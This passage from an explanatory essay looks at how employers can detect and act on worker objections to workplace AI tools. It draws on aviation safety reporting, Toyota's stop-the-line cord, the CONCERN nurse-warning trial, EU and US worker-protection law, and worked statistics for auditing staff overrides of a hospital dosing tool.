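Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang of Harvard Business School, whom Dunham interviewed, call it "symbolic adoption" when people appear to accept a tool without adopting it. They think people do this mainly because AI threatens their sense of competence. If so, many of those who pretend know of no fault in the tool. But others may have stopped relying on it because it kept getting things wrong, and the employer can't tell the two groups apart. When someone openly refuses to use a tool, the employer can at least ask why.

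### How a 90% usage rate can mislead

Suppose a firm requires its 200 employees to use an AI assistant every week. An update in February makes the assistant much less accurate.

| What employees do | January | March |
|---|---|---|
| Use the assistant's output in their work | 110 | 40 |
| Run the assistant, discard the output and do the work themselves | 40 | 110 |
| Run needless tasks to meet the target | 30 | 30 |
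| Don't use the assistant | 20 | 20 |
| **Usage rate on the dashboard** | **90%** | **90%** |

The share of staff who use the output has fallen from 55% to 20%, but the usage rate hasn't changed. Without the target, most of the people who discarded the output would probably have stopped opening the assistant. The dashboard would then have shown a sharp fall in usage, giving the firm a reason to examine the update. With the target, a 90% usage rate is about as likely with a bad assistant as with a good one, so its likelihood ratio is close to one and it provides almost no evidence about quality.

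The firm also pays twice for the work of the 110 people who run the assistant and then do the job themselves. They know more about its failures than anyone else at the firm, but the dashboard counts them as successful users. To find them, the firm would have to compare the assistant's drafts with the finished work, or ask people how much of the output they kept.

### The case for pushing people to try AI

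Employers have a reasonable argument for some pressure. Someone who has never used a tool has little basis for judging its accuracy, and people who avoid it may never discover that it has improved. Gil Luria, a technology analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, criticised Amazon's reported incentives but also said that most people won't try something new without an incentive. "Humans are rigid in how they do things", he said (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*).

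Two of the field studies support part of this argument. The sales staff in China used their AI tool more after a period of compulsory use, and the medical-device company's quota led many more people to try its assistant. But neither study shows that people got better at telling good output from bad, which workers must be able to do if their employer wants accurate objections.

Executives also point to the output of their heaviest users. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive", according to Roytburg. Even if that estimate is right, an excellent engineer who finds a lot of useful work for AI will use many tokens, and other engineers wouldn't necessarily become excellent by using as many.

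Amazon made a broader claim in an October 2026 memo to its software engineers, published by Terkowitz (2026) in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. The company called measures such as token usage "deeply flawed" but said, without giving figures, that they correlate well with the results that matter. The correlation may exist because teams that were already productive took up AI sooner, and it may disappear once people start using AI to raise their numbers rather than as they see fit.

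Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* that the memo also tells engineers it is "a finding, not a failing" if AI tools don't help with their work, and asks them to document the reasons and take them to their manager. This is good advice, and it contradicts the belief that only a poor worker would have such a complaint. But the memo also says that people who are not adopting AI are falling behind, and tells managers to look at the tenth percentile of AI use to find out why those teams aren't using it effectively. Neely (2026), a technology adviser, points out in the comment *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* that an engineer who reports a negative finding may end up in the group that managers are watching.

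Asking the lightest users why they use the tool so little is sensible if managers are prepared to hear that the tool is at fault. Managers should also ask some of the heavy users, since people who pretend to use AI won't appear in the bottom tenth. Neely would judge an AI programme by what happens to the first credible person who says the tool didn't help. Colleagues will probably do the same, as the woman at the financial firm did when she heard how her boss had answered someone else.

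## Trials and working systems for hearing safety objections

People report faults more readily when whoever receives the report cannot punish them for it. US aviation has used this principle for fifty years, and some factories and hospitals have found other ways to get warnings from frontline workers. Nobody designed these systems for objections to AI tools, but employers can borrow from them.

### Confidential reports from pilots

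In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their company, but there was no way to share the warning with other airlines (NASA, 2021).

In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a safety reporting programme that received no reports in six months. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the airline pilots' union told the FAA that a reporting system would work only if someone other than the FAA received the information. In April 1976 NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System with FAA funding.

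Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can file a report when they think someone compromised safety, whether they did it themselves or only saw it. The FAA calls this reporting system voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. The regulation that NASA (2016) quotes bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes.

If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it but will waive the penalty when the person reported the incident to NASA within ten days. The mistake must also have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the person in violation of its rules during the previous five years. When the FAA moved to narrow the immunity in 1979, pilots' groups warned that people would stop reporting. But by September 2017, the system had received more than 1,485,000 reports and was getting almost 8,000 a month,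 according to NASA (2017).

Linda Connell, then the programme's director, told NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, that the programme had never violated a reporter's confidentiality. She also credited the reports with producing the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. The number of accidents the system has prevented is hard to estimate, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same decades. The number of reports also doesn't show how common a hazard is, because people choose what to report.

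By 2017 NASA had issued about 6,350 alerts, or one for every 234 reports. An employer who expected most reports to reveal a serious fault would probably have closed a reporting system like this early.

### Toyota's cord and the right to stop work

On a traditional Toyota assembly line, a worker who sees a problem pulls a cord above the line to call a team leader. The line stops only if the leader can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that work area. The worker therefore gets a quick response without having to prove that the problem justifies stopping the line.

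The best-known evidence comes from Fremont, California, where General Motors closed a poorly performing plant in 1982. Toyota and General Motors reopened it together in 1984, under Toyota's management and with many of the same workers. Quality improved greatly and absenteeism fell. But Toyota also changed training, team organisation and much else, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the cord that workers could pull to stop the line.

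Amazon's product manager did something similar by agreeing within minutes to suspend the staffing software's enforcement. A Toyota team leader would then be expected to look for the cause, a step an employer could easily skip once the complaint had stopped.

Stop-work rights let a worker refuse a dangerous task. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court heard the case of two maintenance workers who had refused to walk on a mesh screen high above a factory floor. A colleague had fallen through it to his death less than two weeks before. Whirlpool sent them home without pay and reprimanded them. The court upheld the federal rule that protected them. The rule applies when a worker reasonably fears death or serious injury, has no reasonable alternative and cannot wait for an inspector. Where possible, the worker must also have asked the employer to fix the danger first.

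The rule covers only dangers to the worker. A warehouse worker whose software sets a pace that could cause serious injury might be able to use it, but a nurse who fears that a tool will poison a patient could not. Little controlled evidence exists on how stop-work rights affect injuries. Workers who fear for their jobs may not use these rights, so a low number of refusals, like a low number of complaints, is weak evidence of safety.

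### The CONCERN trial

An employer can also use what workers know without asking them to report anything. The University of Colorado Anschutz explains that nurses who are worried about a patient change how they measure that patient, and might take an extra blood pressure reading in the middle of the night. They also write comments in the record. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* notes that colleagues rarely look at these comments, even though a nurse's concern is a valid reason to intervene before a patient's vital signs change.

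The CONCERN Early Warning System uses machine learning to detect nurses' worry about patients. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, it analyses factors such as how often and when nurses assess a patient, and gives the whole care team a new risk score every hour.

*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) set out the plan for a trial of the system, and the results followed in April 2025. The researchers randomised 74 hospital units in two health systems to work with or without the scores, and the units had about 60,000 admissions in total. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in units with CONCERN and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 admissions.

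AMIA, a medical informatics association, reports that the risk of death fell by 35.6%. The raw percentages imply 42%, so the lower figure presumably allows for differences between the two groups. Stays were more than half a day shorter, and the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower. Liu, in a commentary for clinicians, was impressed but advised hospitals to expand their intensive care capacity before adopting such a system, presumably because earlier warnings would send more patients there.

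The trial is strong evidence that nurses have knowledge that would help patients but that their colleagues don't otherwise act on in time. It doesn't show how often nurses are right when they object to an AI tool, because CONCERN amplified their judgement rather than offering an alternative to it.

It does suggest a risk that buyers of other software could miss. If a hospital automated its measurements and had AI write the notes, the charts might no longer show which patients the nurses were worried about. A nurse who disliked the new software might not think to mention this, since few nurses would know how informative the timing of their readings was. Nurses might also change how they chart if managers used the same data to judge their work.

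### Legal and contractual protection in late 2026

*Article 26* of the European Union's AI Act (European Commission) requires employers who use "high-risk" AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. A well-documented safety objection could give an employer such a reason, which is a good argument for putting objections in writing.

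These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to begin in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including many in hiring and managing workers, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation also weakened employers' duty to ensure that staff understand AI, and now requires only that they take measures to support that understanding.

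Many tools will never be covered by the rules. A coding assistant, for example, is not normally high-risk. Staffing software is high-risk if it allocates tasks according to people's individual behaviour or traits, so a program that treats workers as interchangeable might not be covered, but improving it to account for their differences might bring it under the rules.

The Act also gives workers a right to be informed about a system, which is weaker than a right to be consulted. The European Commission's *Recital 92* preserves duties to consult under other laws. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still lets countries and collective agreements give workers more favourable terms.

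Germany has some of the strongest rules of this kind. An elected works council must agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and a conciliation committee decides if the two sides can't agree. Since 2021, works councils have also been able to bring in an expert more easily, at the employer's expense, when they have to assess AI. But the veto covers only tools that can monitor staff, regardless of how well they work. In 2024 a Hamburg court found that a works council had no such veto where staff used ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer could not see what they did there. Senior executives can't vote in works council elections, and many smaller workplaces have never elected a council.

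Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, although some countries may be slow to implement this, according to the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu. The EU's AI Office also has a confidential reporting tool. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to report on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. But a worker can hardly report an employer for breaching duties that don't start until December 2027, and an AI tool can be useless without breaking any rule.

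US federal employees can also report gross mismanagement, even when it is legal. A case at the Department of Veterans Affairs shows that such reports can be useful but slow to work. *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) describes a fellow who joined the department in October 2020 to help shorten the wait for disability benefits. The department's AI tool was supposed to save three to five days per decision. The fellow told a supervisor in March 2021 that its predictions were wrong, then analysed 716,000 claims and found that the tool was delaying them by five days on average, and complicated ones by nine weeks.

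The department approved the fellow's blog post about the problems, but then brought the tool back in a new version with the same underlying model. The fellow took the matter to the chief technology officer in May. In July the department withdrew the tool because it probably did not reduce waiting times. The day before the withdrawal, the chief technology officer had recommended ending the fellow's contract. The department removed the fellow, whose performance rating was "Fully Successful", on 7 July.

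An appeals board dismissed the fellow's complaint without considering whether the removal was a reprisal. On 22 September 2026 a federal appeals court reversed that decision, finding the disclosures detailed and well supported on their face. The court has not found that the department retaliated, and the fellow may still lose. If the fellow wins, the victory will come more than five years after the removal, and few other workers will have 716,000 records to support their objection.

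US law gives private-sector employees only partial protection when they raise safety objections. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws cover reports of lawbreaking but not of dangers that are still legal. The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations, but it has not become law. Federal labour law protects employees who complain together about their working conditions, but it excludes supervisors, a category that would probably include many of Amazon's warehouse managers.

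State action has concentrated on workers at companies that develop AI. California's 2025 AI safety law protects some whistleblowers at large AI developers, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). New York's attorney general has invited confidential reports from workers at AI companies (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). Neither measure is aimed at workers, such as nurses or lawyers, whose employers only use AI.

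In September 2026 California banned employers from relying on AI to make firing decisions and from using biometric data to predict workers' emotions. It will require written notice when AI causes mass layoffs. Nothing in Associated Press' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) suggests these laws protect workers who object to an AI tool. An older California law does protect hospital staff who complain about unsafe care, whatever makes it unsafe.

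Some US nurses' unions have negotiated contract terms on AI, such as advance notice of new tools or a promise that software will not replace a nurse's professional judgement. These terms suit safety objections better than most whistleblower laws do, because a nurse doesn't have to show that anyone broke the law. But they bind only the hospitals that signed them, and most American nurses don't belong to a union.

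### A programme for introducing a tool

An employer can fill many of these gaps with its own rules. Suppose a hospital is introducing an AI tool that recommends drug doses. The programme below combines practices supported by earlier evidence, but nobody has tested them all together.

1. Ask staff to predict failures before they see the tool's output. Each person should write down alone which kinds of case it will get wrong, so that twenty copies of one opinion don't look like twenty opinions. Suppose that several nurses name patients with poor kidney function, and the tool then errs in 12 of 100 such cases and 3 of 100 others. The nurses probably know something its designers missed, even if they can't explain it. If the error rates are the same, the hospital has a reason to give that particular objection less weight. A dated prediction also prevents anyone from claiming afterwards that the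 failure was obvious.

2. Run the tool beside existing practice. For the first few weeks it should recommend doses that only the trial team can see, while doctors prescribe as usual. The team compares the two and steps in if either is dangerous. This also records how well staff perform unaided, which the hospital will need if it later wants to check for deskilling. The hospital can then give the tool to randomly chosen wards, as the CONCERN researchers did, and compare what happens to patients.

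3. Provide separate channels for safety and job concerns. Pharmacists and engineers can investigate a wrong dose, but only managers can negotiate over redundancies. If both subjects go to the same meeting, managers may treat a warning about doses as a bargaining position, or staff may drop it in exchange for job security. Some complaints belong in both channels. A nurse who says that the tool will leave too few people on the night shift is talking about jobs and about patients, and nobody should reject the complaint for being in the wrong form.

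4. Let staff override the tool, and record why. A short list of reasons is enough: information not in the record, an error in the record, an impractical recommendation, a different clinical judgement, or "something seems wrong". The last option gives an experienced nurse a way to act on tacit knowledge. Choosing a reason should take a few seconds, because nurses who already stay late without pay will not fill in long forms. Whoever decides on promotions should not see who overrode what.

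5. Name one person who must answer every safety objection in writing by a fixed date. The answer should say what that person checked and found. This person needs the authority to suspend the tool and should not be the executive whose bonus depends on the launch, for much the same reason that pilots wanted NASA and not the FAA to receive their reports. In the Veterans Affairs case, one of the judges wrote that the department appeared unresponsive to reasonable attempts to raise concerns.

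6. Decide in advance what will pause the tool. One confirmed case of serious harm might be enough. For less severe events the hospital can use a count. Suppose pharmacists already check every prescription for doses high enough to injure someone, and they normally stop two such recommendations from the tool each week. If the errors are independent, chance alone will produce six or more in a week about once every 60 weeks. If the underlying rate triples, a threshold of six has a 55% chance of being reached in the first week and an 80% chance within two. The pharmacists' count also doesn't depend on whether nurses are willing to complain.

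7. Protect people who object, on terms as exact as aviation's. The hospital could promise not to discipline anyone for an override made in good faith and explained by the end of the shift, and exclude deliberate harm. It can keep names confidential, but on a ward with a dozen nurses everyone may guess who complained. Someone outside the project should therefore check each year whether people who objected received worse ratings or shifts, or lost their contracts more often, than colleagues who did not.

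8. Retest old objections on every new version. The hospital should save each confirmed failure and run it again, along with close variants, whenever the vendor updates the model. If the tool fails a case 30% of the time, a single run has a 70% chance of missing the fault, but ten runs have only a 3% chance of missing it every time. When the tool passes reliably, the named person should tell staff that the objection is out of date. A new version number is not enough, as the Veterans Affairs tool showed when it returned with the same model inside.

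The hospital will also need to add new cases to the test, because a vendor who knows the old ones may fix those and little else.

### Auditing overrides and accepted outputs

Suppose the tool recommends 10,000 doses in a month and staff override 300 of them. The hospital picks 60 of the overrides at random and asks two pharmacists which dose was better, without telling them which one came from the tool. They judge that staff were right in 21 cases, or 35%. The usual approximate 95% confidence interval is

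0.35 ± 1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 60),

or roughly 23% to 47%. A manager who saw only this result might want to ban overrides. The reason codes point to a better policy.

| Reason for the override | Sampled | Staff were right | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information not in the record | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Any other reason | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| All overrides | 60 | 21 | 35% |

These subgroups are small, but a method suited to small samples gives ranges that don't overlap for how often staff are right, about 53% to 89% when they cite missing information and 7% to 29% otherwise. If exactly one side is right whenever staff and the tool disagree, following staff in all 60 cases gives 21 right doses, and following the tool gives 39. Following staff only when they cite missing information, and the tool otherwise, gives 15 + 34 = 49.

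The pharmacists reviewing an override need to know what the nurse or doctor knew. If a patient said that morning that they had stopped taking another drug, and nobody entered this in the record, a pharmacist who reads only the record will mark a correct override as a mistake. Such an audit would be most likely to misjudge the most useful overrides, which are based on information missing from the record. The pharmacists should therefore speak to the person who made the override, or at least read a note written at the time.

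Having a second person review the other overrides is safer than blocking them. Six of the 40 were right, and if one of those six prevented a fatal overdose, it may matter more than all 34 mistakes. The hospital should also try to add the missing information to the record so that the tool can use it. It should repeat the audit, because staff who learn that one reason gets their overrides through may start choosing it every time.

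Overrides can reveal only the errors that staff noticed. To find the others, the hospital has to check a sample of the 9,700 recommendations that staff accepted. Suppose the pharmacists check 200 of these and find six wrong doses, or 3%. If we again assume that either staff or the tool was right in each override, the estimates for the whole month are as follows.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
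| Staff accepted the recommendation | 9,409 | 291 |
| Staff overrode it | 195 | 105 |

On these figures, the tool made about 396 errors and staff caught 105 of them, or 27%. The estimate is rough, because six errors in 200 is consistent with about 130 to 620 wrong doses among those accepted. But even at the lowest figure, staff missed more errors than they caught, which nobody could have learned from the overrides alone.

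The second sample also helps explain a fall in overrides. If overrides drop from 300 to 150 the next month while the error rate among accepted doses rises from 3% to 5%, the hospital should suspect automation bias, though it will need a sample larger than 200 to be confident.

### Delay, strategic complaints and enforced use

A careful trial delays the benefits of a good tool, and people can die because of the delay. If CONCERN prevents one death per 250 admissions, a hospital with 500 admissions a month that waits six months to adopt it will have about 12 deaths that the tool might have prevented. Objectors rarely have to account for such deaths, because nobody can tell which patients the tool would have saved.

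But hospitals only know that CONCERN works because some wards went without it during a trial. The Veterans Affairs tool was also meant to save time, but a faster launch would have delayed more veterans' claims. The length of a trial should therefore depend on how good the outside evidence is and how easily the employer can reverse a mistake. A hospital adopting a system that has already done well in a large randomised trial might need only a few weeks to check that it works locally. An employer can also set an end date in advance, as Amazon did with its 90 days of "controlled friction", so that a trial does not postpone the decision indefinitely.

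Staff may also use the system strategically, for example by filing dozens of objections to stall a tool that threatens their jobs. This is a reason to base the threshold for pausing a tool on confirmed errors rather than the number of complaints. Investigators can check a specific claim and reject it if it is false, and they can postpone a vague one unless the possible harm is severe. A determined group could still waste a lot of investigators' time. However, aviation's reporting system works partly because it appeals to self-interest. Some pilots surely file reports mainly to avoid a penalty, but NASA still learns about hazards from those reports.

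Amazon's planners raised a harder objection when they argued that nobody could truly measure their staffing algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its recommendations. For many tools, an employer can address this by choosing at random whether to follow the worker or the tool in low-risk disagreements. With 150 disagreements decided each way, it could measure the difference in success rates to within about 11 percentage points.

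That method works less well for a program that balances a whole warehouse. Moving two people out of one area affects several others, so the result of a single decision is weak evidence about the plan, and the plan may fail if managers follow only half of it. Amazon's planners therefore have a good case for enforcing it, but only part of the time. The company could enforce the software's plan on randomly chosen days, let managers decide staffing on the others, and compare output, late packages and injuries across the building. The trial would need enough days to even out busy and quiet periods, and perhaps a gap between the two arrangements so that one day's backlog didn't affect the next day's results.

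Managers would still need an emergency override on the enforced days. If a manager uses it because packages are circling the building or someone is about to get hurt, Amazon should count the override as a result of enforcement.
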